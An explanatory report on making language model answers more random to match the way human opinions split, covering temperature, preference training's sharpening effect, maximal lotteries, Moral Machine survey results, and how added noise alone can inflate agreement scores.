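# Adding randomness to a model's answers to match human judgement, and telling a real gain from noise

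## What random answers and agreement with people mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece, and the software around it picks either the most probable piece or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Developers can adjust the amount of randomness without retraining the model.

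Researchers ask these models questions that divide people, such as opinion polls and moral dilemmas, and compare the answers with human ones. People typically split between the answers, while a model often gives the same one almost every time. Making the model's answers more random can bring them closer to the human split, but this can happen simply because the model started out far too confident, so that almost any loss of confidence would make it look better. Anyone choosing such a method, or judging a claim that it works, needs to distinguish this effect from a real gain.

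### From scores to answers

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that every probability is positive and they sum to 1:

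*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature. The software first divides every score by *T*. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and a higher temperature gives more varied answers.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, each a single token, and every other token has negligible probability. If A's score exceeds B's by 3.89, A is about 49 times as probable as B, or 98% to 2%. A gap of 0.85 would give 70% to 30%.

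To sample an answer in the 98/2 case, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.98, and B otherwise. For a longer answer, it adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure. For a greedy answer, the software takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question should produce the same text each time. A model that gives A 51% and a model that gives A 98% both return A, so greedy answers don't show how strongly a model favours A. Sampled answers do, but only over many repetitions.

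Most answers are several tokens long, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore defined the probability of an answer as the total probability of all the token sequences that express it. There are too many sequences to list, so they estimated this total by sampling repeatedly at temperature 1, sorting the replies by meaning and counting them. The probabilities of all the possible answers to one question form the model's answer distribution. They also asked each question in six forms, using different templates and both orders of the options, because wording and order can affect the replies. This matters when studying randomness, because a model that always picks the first option will look evenly divided when replies from both orders are pooled, even though it answers consistently within each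 order.

### Entropy, and a running case

Entropy measures how spread out an answer distribution is. Its value in bits is minus the sum of each answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 split has 0.88 bits, a 98/2 split has 0.14 bits and certainty has zero. Entropy doesn't fall in proportion to the imbalance, and a 70/30 split is still close to the maximum even though it shows a clear preference. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer has which probability, so a model that splits 30/70 where people split 70/30 matches their entropy exactly but has the opposite preference.

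This report uses one invented example throughout. Of every 100 people who answer a question, 70 choose A and 30 choose B. A model gives A a probability of 98% and B 2%. The model correctly gives the majority's answer the higher probability, but it is overconfident, meaning that its probability for A is much higher than the share of people who choose A.

### Three meanings of agreement

How well the model in this case agrees with people depends on what one counts.

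Matching the majority means returning the answer that most people choose. The model's greedy answer is A, so it matches every time. Its sampled answers match 98% of the time, so by this standard there is almost nothing to fix.

A model matches a randomly drawn person when one answer from the model is the same as that person's answer. Both answers are A with probability 0.98 × 0.70 and both are B with probability 0.02 × 0.30, so they match 69.2% of the time. The greedy answer matches slightly more often, at 70%.

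A model matches the whole split when it gives each answer about as often as people do. A common measure of this is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's probabilities for each answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. In the running case, the model does poorly, with a distance of 0.28, the gap between 98% and 70%.

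A hospital committee that wants to know what most people would recommend needs the majority answer, while a pollster simulating respondents needs the share of people who give each answer. Some studies measure the two separately. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and repeated the set 60 times per model. They recorded agreement with the human majority separately from the match in choice frequencies, and also tested whether a model could infer one person's preferences from a few examples. Among people, 17.31% of responses went against the majority choice, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% among the eight models compared on this measure.

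Those percentages seem to count departures from each group's own usual choice, not from the human majority's. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, against the human majority. If such answers counted as departures, giving them every time in just one of the 14 scenarios would have put the model above 7%, but its figure was 6.19%. A model's answers can therefore vary less than people's and also be wrong about what most people want, and extra randomness addresses only the lack of variation.

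### Why trained models answer more narrowly than people

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Many people with different views wrote that text, which is a reason to expect the base model to give several answers a fair probability. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It often continues with preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model is trained to make the preferred ones more probable.

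Preference training uses comparisons that record which answer someone likes better, but not how many people would have given each answer, so it need not preserve those shares. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment (2025)* gives a mathematical account in which the majority's preferred answer becomes far more probable than its share of human support.

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated part of the effect by training models from two families on answers that people had both written and voted on. In some runs they weighted every answer to a question equally, and in others they gave more weight to answers with better votes. The more strongly they favoured the popular answers, the less probability the model assigned to human answers it had not seen. Favouring the unpopular answers had a similar effect, and so did shuffling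 the weights at random. The loss therefore comes from weighting people's answers unequally, regardless of which answers get more weight.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), by an independent researcher, gives the most direct measurement of narrowed answers. Liu drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite popular misconceptions, and grouped answers whose wording overlapped enough. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. For comparison, by our arithmetic, ten draws from a 98/2 distribution all match about 82% of the time, and ten draws from a 70/30 distribution all match about 3% of the time.

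To see whether post-training was responsible, Liu compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions. The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%, and the average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The share varied widely across models, with 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It also depended on the length of the answers. In a run on 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share from 32% to 8%. The study used open models of modest size and factual questions with no human split to compare against, so ten identical answers may simply all be correct. The results show that post-training can remove variety, but they can't show how much variety people would have wanted.

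It is less clear than Liu suggests that preference training is the main cause of the narrowing. In the Zephyr chain of models, the single-group share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both steps, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In the Tulu-3 chain, the average rose slightly after preference training, and the single-group share ended at 0.5%.

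Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a test very close to the running case. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, called it 200 times, and got A every time. When they asked it to write down the probabilities instead, it gave 70 and 30. They then compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five such targets. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. There were exceptions, such as the post-trained Llama matching the 70/30 target more closely than its base did. Mistral's developers describe the post-trained model as having had supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so preference training is not the only stage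 that narrows answers.

On opinion questions, the models' narrowed answers match people's badly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 four-option economics questions from a Pew survey, with the models answering in free text as individual respondents. The average distance from the human split was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained ones, even with the post-trained models' temperature raised to 1.5. Giving each option 25% scored 0.27, so the base models barely improved on an even split by that measure. They beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on a measure that gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale, which is better evidence that they carry some information about opinion.

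Post-training does harm mainly on divisive questions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions across 20 datasets of human answers. Where people nearly all agreed, post-training improved the match by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at about 0.8 on an entropy scale from 0 to 1. A question that splits people 70/30 has an entropy of 0.88, so it would lie just inside the region where post-training does harm. Some of the difference may come from how the answers were obtained, because the researchers read probabilities directly from the base models but asked the post-trained ones to state percentages.

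Lost variety explains only part of the mismatch between models and people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the individual responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, though the average effect was small (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models). The models' most probable answer also matched people less often, which would not have happened if post-training had only made the models more certain. Post-training therefore also changes which answer is most probable, and raising the temperature does not change how the answers are ranked.

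### Two readings of a better score

Suppose a developer adds randomness, and the model's answers in the running example move from 98/2 to 80/20. Their distance from the human split falls from 0.28 to 0.10.

One reading is that the model now reflects human doubt. Its scores already contained information about how far people disagree on a question, but this didn't show in its narrow answers until randomness was added. If so, answers should vary a good deal more on questions that divide people and hardly more on questions where they agree. The result from Jang and colleagues shows that this is possible in principle, because a model that can write down a split it fails to produce has the information in some form. On 100 real opinion questions, the distribution GPT-4o stated when asked was an average distance of 0.22 from the survey results, against 0.46 when the researchers pooled its answers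 under 100 different personas.

The other reading is that the model became less confident by a similar amount on every question and did not get better at predicting which answers people prefer or where they disagree. On a question where 98 of 100 people choose A and the model's original split was also 98/2, the same move to 80/20 would raise the distance from 0 to 0.18. A test made up mostly of divisive questions would still show a gain on average.

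Jang and colleagues vary the prompt to make a model's answers more varied. They point out that if the model otherwise gives the same answer every time, almost any added spread lowers its error, so the drop alone can't show that the new variety has any structure.

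## Which kinds of agreement randomness can improve

When a model's usual answer is already the most popular one, adding any randomness lowers its agreement with the majority and with a person drawn at random. But it can bring the model's mix of answers closer to the mix people give, if the amount of randomness is roughly right. Randomness can also help when majority preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no answer beats all the others.

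### Agreement with a person drawn at random

Suppose that a share *p*ₖ of people choose answer *k*, and that the model gives answer *k* with probability *q*ₖ. The model and a randomly drawn person agree with probability Σₖ *q*ₖ*p*ₖ. Because the model's probabilities add up to 1, this sum is a weighted average of the shares, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it:

Σₖ *q*ₖ*p*ₖ ≤ maxₖ *p*ₖ

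The model reaches this limit by always giving the most popular answer. Choosing answers at random can't do better, but it can do equally well if several answers tie for most popular and the model chooses only among those.

In the running case, a model that answers A with probability *q* agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. The model therefore agrees 70% of the time if it always answers A, 58% if it answers A and B in the same 70/30 proportion as people, and 50% if it tosses a coin. Answering in proportion does worse than always answering A because the model answers B 30% of the time, and only 30% of people agree with B.

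The limit depends on people's most popular answer, which may not be the model's greedy answer. A model that always answers B in the running case agrees with 30% of people, and choosing by coin flip would raise that to 50%. Dickerson and colleagues also gave their models kidney dilemmas from an earlier study, which had designed some of them to divide opinion. On several of these, most models consistently chose the patient most people had not chosen. Choosing at random would improve agreement there, but only because the models' usual answer was unpopular. Always choosing the other patient would improve it more.

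### Matching the split

A model that always gives the same answer can't match the split in a divided population, so randomness is necessary for this target. In the running case, where 70% of people choose A, a model that always answers A has a total variation distance of 0.30 from the human split. The distance is zero only if the model answers A 70% of the time.

But randomness can also reduce the distance when it has nothing to do with what people think. A coin flip is at a distance of 0.20 from the 70/30 split, while always giving the majority answer is at 0.30. If a share *p* of people choose the majority answer, the fixed answer is at a distance of 1 − *p* and the coin flip at *p* − 0.5, so the coin flip is closer whenever *p* is below 75%. On a test of two-answer questions with majorities under 75%, a developer could replace a model that always gives the majority answer with a coin flip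 and report a better match.

The table compares four ways of answering the question in the running case.

| Way of answering | Gives the majority's answer | Agrees with a random person | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| A 98% of the time | 98% | 69.2% | 0.28 |
| A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

Moving from 98/2 to 70/30 removes all of the distance and costs about 11 percentage points of agreement with a random person.

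### Preferences that run in a circle

So far each person has picked an answer. Preference training instead uses comparisons between pairs of answers, and these can leave every fixed answer with a weakness.

Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences into a decision, call this a Condorcet cycle.

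Whichever answer a model always gives, there is another that two thirds of people prefer. A model that instead chooses among the three with equal probability ties with a rival that always answers A. When the model also answers A, the comparison is a tie and counts as one half. When it answers B, a third of people prefer its answer to A, and when it answers C, two thirds do. The model's average score is therefore (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2. By symmetry, it also ties with a rival that always answers B or always answers C, and so with any mixture of the three.

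This is consistent with the proof about fixed answers. Against a rival known in advance, some fixed answer does at least as well as any lottery. For example, the best reply to B is always A. The lottery is better only when the goal is to do as well as possible against the worst-case rival.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned that goal into a training method. They first train a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy, meaning the language model's distribution over answers, that does best against its strongest rival:

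π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of *P*(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two players who each choose a policy, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Standard preference training instead uses a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent circular preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

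Social choice theory already called such a solution a maximal lottery, meaning a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats by majority margin. The margin of A over B is the number of people who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that the Nash objective leads to a maximal lottery, assuming that people who are indifferent pick at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds the condition that training must not penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. The practical algorithms of Munos and colleagues include such a penalty, so they only approximate the lottery.

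A maximal lottery is not a way of matching the human split. In the running case, A's margin over B is 40 per 100 people. If the lottery gives A with probability *q* and a rival gives A with probability *r*, the lottery's expected margin is 40(*q* − *r*). For this to be non-negative against every rival, *q* must be 1, so the maximal lottery always answers A. Whenever one answer beats every other in head-to-head votes, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. Even when the majority preferences form a circle, the lottery needn't follow the shares of people. Suppose 40% of people hold the ranking A, B, C, 35% hold B, C, A and 25% hold C, A, B. By our arithmetic, the maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. More people rank B first than rank C first, but B gets a smaller share.

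The strongest practical argument for such a lottery is stability. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, a model that maximises reward gives the same answer every time. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the model always gives a different answer. The Nash solution gives the three answers about 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time in the first case, and these proportions barely change in the second.

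Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which they trained to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population whose preferences over red, green and blue formed a cycle. Reward-based training produced a model that always answered green. A method from the Nash family produced one that named each colour about a third of the time.

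Another of their experiments shows a fault that randomness can't fix. Two of five people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. A majority put blue first, but red wins more comparisons in total, 7 to blue's 6, because everyone prefers red to green. Reward-based training gave red a probability close to 1, while the Nash-type method gave blue a probability close to 1. Making the reward-trained model's answers more random would produce more blue answers, but red would remain the most likely answer. Both experiments used one question and artificial preferences, so they show how the methods behave when circles occur, but not how often real people's preferences form circles.

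### How preference training sharpens a split

Preference training can make a model as overconfident as the one in the running example, even when its reward model exactly matches the split in human judgements.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))), where *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ are the two rewards. A 70/30 preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward without moving too far from its starting version. They choose the policy π that maximises

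Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

The sums run over all answers *y*, and π₀ is the starting model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty weight β sets how much this divergence counts.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. The derivative of the expression with respect to π(*y*), which is *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) − β, must therefore have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

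π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers, the trained model's odds of A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by the human odds raised to the power 1/β.

If the starting model is evenly divided and 70% of people prefer A, the trained model's split depends only on the penalty weight β. A weight of 1 gives 70/30, which matches people exactly. A weight of 0.5 squares the human odds and gives about 84.5/15.5. A weight of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power and gives about 99.98/0.02. The 98/2 model in the running case corresponds to a weight of about 0.22. With no penalty, the model would always choose the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority were only 51%.

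The result also depends on the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1, a starting split of 90/10 becomes 95.5/4.5, and a starting split of 10/90 becomes about 21/79, so the trained model still favours B although 70% of people prefer A. In the extreme case, the starting model gives one of two answers practically no probability, and training can't bring that answer back, however many people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.) They attribute collapse mainly to lopsided starting models, with a small penalty weight making the distortion worse.

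They found that starting models were very lopsided in practice. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared their probabilities. The starting model usually gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the response gets longer. That explanation applies more to free text than to questions with one-token answers.

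As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so training maximizes the average reward plus the entropy of the model's answers, measured with natural logarithms. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with a weight of 1 and a starting model that gives every answer equal probability, so a 70/30 preference produces 70/30 answers. They prove that the only other penalties of this general form that reproduce the reward model's split are variants that add terms with no effect on the solution.

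The plain entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading probability widely, failed on real text because nearly all possible token sequences are meaningless and the bonus encourages the model to produce them. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses whose probability under the starting model exceeded a cutoff, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

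They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with a public dataset of human preferences. For each prompt, they measured the divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preference between them. In the results they highlight, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. Across the penalty weights they tried, the best cutoff reduced the divergence by 13% to 41%, by our arithmetic.

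These results are weaker evidence of better agreement with people than they may seem. Xiao and colleagues compared the models with the reward model, not with a distribution of human answers, so any error in the reward model affects the results. The training also changed the text in other ways. In the highlighted Llama run, average response length more than doubled. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method adds a bonus for entropy, so a closer match to a reward model's preferences need not mean more varied answers. The researchers suggest that the model concentrated on responses above the cutoff.

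Preference matching and maximal lotteries both address the complaint that trained models ignore minorities, but they have different targets. When three equal groups have preferences that form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, both methods give each answer a third of the time. When 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, preference matching gives B 30% of the time, while the maximal lottery never gives it.

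### Whether one user wants a random answer

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values differ. One way to pursue it is to make a model's answers vary as people's do. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and about 300,000 of them would have chosen B. A model that always answers A pushes all of them toward A. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A 90/10 split among customers calls for a different menu than a 20/80 split, so the chain needs a model that gets the proportions right. Dickerson and colleagues add that a model that always recommends the same patient for a kidney hides reasonable disagreement and makes its recommendation look more authoritative than it is.

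These are good reasons to know how people split, but they don't justify giving each user a random draw from that split. A user who asks once and gets B doesn't learn that 70% of people would have chosen A, or that another draw might have given A. Two people in the same situation may also get opposite advice for no reason that either could discover.

A model could instead say that about 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. Every user then sees the disagreement, and the reply doesn't need to vary. The survey test by Jang and colleagues showed that this can also be more accurate than pooling many separate answers. However, the model has to know the split, and a confident but wrong percentage could mislead people more than a plain opinion would. A shorter option is to give the majority view and label it as such, but this doesn't tell the user how large the minority is.

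Neither option works for every purpose. Sampling in proportion is the right rule for simulating survey respondents, but a system that has to act can't carry out 70% of one action and 30% of another. Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only on opinion-based prompts with no single correct answer.

Before matching a split, one should also check what people were disagreeing about. The Moral Machine, a large online survey, asked people whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash and gave them two options per question. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format created preferences people didn't really hold. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, to treat the two groups equally. Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women,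 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those offered the third option chose equal treatment.

A model that matched the forced-choice split perfectly would save the women about 88% of the time and the men about 12%, which almost nobody asked for. The spread of answers in the first group came largely from the forced-choice question, so adding randomness to match it would reproduce a disagreement that mostly disappeared once people could say what they wanted.

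The effect was smaller on other questions and depended on the wording. In the first study, the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so people may have taken it to mean that nobody would die. A second study, with 843 Americans, described it as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) compares the two sets of results. The share who chose equality between children and elderly people fell from 77.3% in the first study to 61.1% in the second, and the share who chose it between saving more lives and saving fewer fell from 39.7% to 17.9%.

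The Moral Machine researchers replied that they had let 585,531 participants correct the preferences implied by their choices, using sliders that could be set to the middle. Paulo and colleagues report that the strong preferences, including the one for saving the young, stayed strong. Participants moved sliders to the middle mainly where the original preference had been weak, as with gender. Paulo and colleagues caution that people may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. Both kinds of evidence therefore suggest that many people want the genders treated equally, but the evidence conflicts on age.

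It is also unclear what people meant by equality, so a preference for equal treatment isn't necessarily a preference for random answers. Paulo and colleagues distinguish impartiality, where the car ignores who the people are, from random choice, where it in effect tosses a coin. The two may lead to similar results over many crashes if the choice is between one man and one woman. If it is between one person and five, an impartial car can still count lives, while a coin would kill the larger group half the time. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people might reject equality if researchers told them that it meant a random choice, and point out that only 0.3% of people preferred to save fewer lives. That figure is inconclusive, because always saving fewer people is a different policy from tossing a coin, and nobody in these studies chose between a coin and an impartial rule.

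### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person

A 70/30 split can arise in more than one way. Perhaps 70 people in 100 would always answer A and the other 30 would always answer B. Or perhaps each of the 100 would answer A 70% of the time. A survey that asks everyone once gives the same result in both cases.

Asking the same people again would show whether a 70/30 split comes from stable disagreement or from people who are each torn. If it is all stable disagreement, everyone would repeat their first answer. If everyone is equally torn and answers afresh each time, only 58% would repeat it, because the chance of two matching answers is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3. Real populations probably lie between these extremes.

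If people disagree with each other but are individually consistent, random answers would be a poor substitute for asking the user, because a model that knows something about the user can in principle match them every time. If each person is torn, even a model that knows the user perfectly can match at most 70% of their answers on average, and random answers imitate that person fairly well.

Matching the human split on each question separately can also produce combinations of answers that no real person gave. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 answer B to two related questions and the other 70 answer A to both. A model that draws its answers independently at 70/30 matches the split on each question. But by our arithmetic, it gives one A and one B 42% of the time, which no real person did, and gives B twice only 9% of the time instead of 30%. Anyone using a model to simulate individual respondents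 has to check these combinations as well as the totals for each question.

Hesitation is different because people can express it in a single answer. Dickerson and colleagues repeated their 14 kidney choices with the option of flipping a coin to decide. People chose the coin at a fairly steady rate across the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose them.

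They then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were to flip a coin. None of the models had chosen the coin before training, and afterwards they chose it often. But they had not learned when to choose it. More than 60% of their coin flips fell on cases where people had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people had wanted the coin. A model sampled at a higher temperature would instead name one patient on some runs and the other patient on others, so a doctor who asked once would see a definite recommendation rather than a coin flip.

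## How noise alone can raise an agreement score

A model's answers can move closer to people's answers without the model learning anything about people. Suppose a test has many two-answer questions. On half of the questions, 65% of people choose A, and on the other half, 35% do. A model gives A a probability of 95% every time. It is off by 0.30 on the first half and by 0.60 on the second, so its mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.225.

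A coin gives A a 50% probability on every question, so it is always off by 0.15 and its mean squared error is 0.0225, a tenth of the model's. Both the coin and the model give the same probabilities on the two halves of the test. The coin does better because 50% lies between 65% and 35%, while 95% is far from both. Replacing the model with the coin is an extreme case of diluted confidence, which means lowering confidence equally on all questions without adding knowledge.

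Something similar happened with real data. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 judgements on each of several thousand sentence pairs. People had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On one set of 1,599 pairs, giving all three answers equal probability matched the human split better than any of the nine trained models did. Its KL divergence from the human split was 0.36, while the models' ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. The model with the lowest divergence picked the majority answer least often. Three kinds of model came in two sizes, and each time the larger one picked the majority answer more often but had a higher divergence.

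Those models were small by later standards. *Lost in Inference* (2024) made the same comparison with newer models and found that they came closer to the human split than equal probabilities did, though not nearly as close as one group of people comes to another. But some models still do worse than equal probabilities. Hu and colleagues scored 45 models on a scale where an even split gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. The best model reached 40.8, and ten scored below zero. One of those ten, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, scored −21, so a developer could gain 21 points by ignoring the model and giving every option the same probability.

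### Mixing in an even split

A developer can also replace only a share λ of a model's answers with coin tosses. If the model gives A probability *q*, the new probability of A is (1 − λ)*q* + λ/2.

It helps to measure everything from the halfway point. Let *d* = *q* − 0.5 be the model's lean towards A, and let *h* = *p* − 0.5 be people's lean, where *p* is the share who choose A. Mixing multiplies the model's lean by *s* = 1 − λ, so the error on a question becomes *sd* − *h*. Squaring this and averaging over all questions gives

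*E*(*s*) = *s*²*D* − 2*sC* + *H*

where *D* is the average of *d*², *C* is the average of *d* × *h*, and *H* is the average of *h*². Subtracting the original error, *E*(1), shows that mixing lowers the error exactly when

λ < 2(1 − *C*/*D*)

The ratio *C*/*D* compares people's leans with the model's. If it is 1 or more, the model isn't overconfident on average and no amount of mixing helps. If it is below 1, a small amount helps. If it is below one half, a coin flip scores better than the model.

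In the example with two halves, *C* is zero because the model's constant lean towards A is right on one half and equally wrong on the other, so more mixing is always better. In the running case, where the model gives 98% and people split 70/30, the ratio is 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. A coin beats the model here too, but keeping 42% of the model's lean is best because it gives exactly 70/30.

Total variation distance and KL divergence don't follow this formula, but both are convex, which means that a mixture's error can't exceed the weighted average of the errors of its parts:

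error(mixture) ≤ (1 − λ) × error(model) + λ × error(even split)

If an even split scores better than the model, mixing any amount of it into the model's answers improves the score. This holds for any number of answers and for the average over a whole test.

### Shrinking a list of preferences

Researchers can also describe preferences as a list of numbers, one for each factor in a dilemma, such as a patient's age or the number of lives at stake. Each number records how strongly the factor sways choices, and zero means indifference. Call the model's list *m* and people's list *h*, and treat both as vectors. Shrinkage multiplies every entry of *m* by the same factor *s*, between 0 and 1. The squared distance from people's preferences is then

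|*h* − *sm*|² = |*h*|² − 2*s*(*h*·*m*) + *s*²|*m*|²

where *h*·*m* is the sum of the products of matching entries. The derivative with respect to *s* is −2(*h*·*m*) + 2*s*|*m*|². Setting it to zero gives the best factor:

*s*\* = (*h*·*m*) / |*m*|²

Since *h*·*m* equals |*h*||*m*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, substituting *s*\* into the formula gives a squared distance of |*h*|²(1 − cos² θ). The smallest distance that shrinkage can reach is therefore |*h*| sin θ.

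This assumes that the vectors point broadly the same way, with an angle below 90 degrees. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the model's preferences don't help, and the best factor is zero, which makes the model indifferent to everything and puts it at a distance of |*h*| from people's preferences. If *s*\* is above 1, the model's preferences are already too weak, and shrinking them makes the match worse.

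For example, suppose two factors sway people by 0.3 and 0.4, and sway a model by 0.9 and 0.3. The distance between the lists is 0.61. Multiplying the model's list by 0.39/0.90, or about 0.43, brings it as close to the people's list as scaling can. The model's numbers become 0.39 and 0.13, and the distance falls by more than half, to 0.28. But the first factor still sways the model three times as much as the second, while the second sways people more.

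Shrinkage alone could not bring that model closer than 0.28. If a method reduced the distance to 0.20, it must have changed the direction of the vector, meaning the relative weight of the two factors. But a method can change the direction and still end up above 0.28.

A change of direction can also occur without better judgement. Estimates from a small number of answers change direction by chance. Temperature can also turn a list of probabilities slightly, because it doesn't shrink all leans by the same factor. A temperature of 2 moves 98/2 to 87.5/12.5, which keeps 78% of the lean, but moves 70/30 to about 60/40, which keeps 52%. On two-answer questions, temperature shrinks the logarithm of the odds by the same factor for every question, so a fair test of temperature would calculate the limit on that scale.

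Forecasters have a close counterpart to this split between length and direction. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, divides the squared error of a set of forecasts into three parts: a mismatch in how much forecasts and outcomes vary, a shortfall in how well they move together, and a difference between their averages. For preference vectors measured from zero, the same algebra gives

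|*m* − *h*|² = (|*m*| − |*h*|)² + 2|*m*||*h*|(1 − cos θ)

The second term depends on the model's length as well as on direction, so only the cosine itself shows whether the direction has changed. In the example with two factors, shrinkage cuts the second term from 0.169 to 0.073 although the angle stays at about 35 degrees.

### What proper scoring rules reward

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if stating the true probabilities earns the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement earns a worse one. Such rules give a forecaster no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

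The Brier score is the best-known example. For a two-answer question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability of A and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if they choose B. Lower is better. In the running case, a model that states *q* has an expected score of

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

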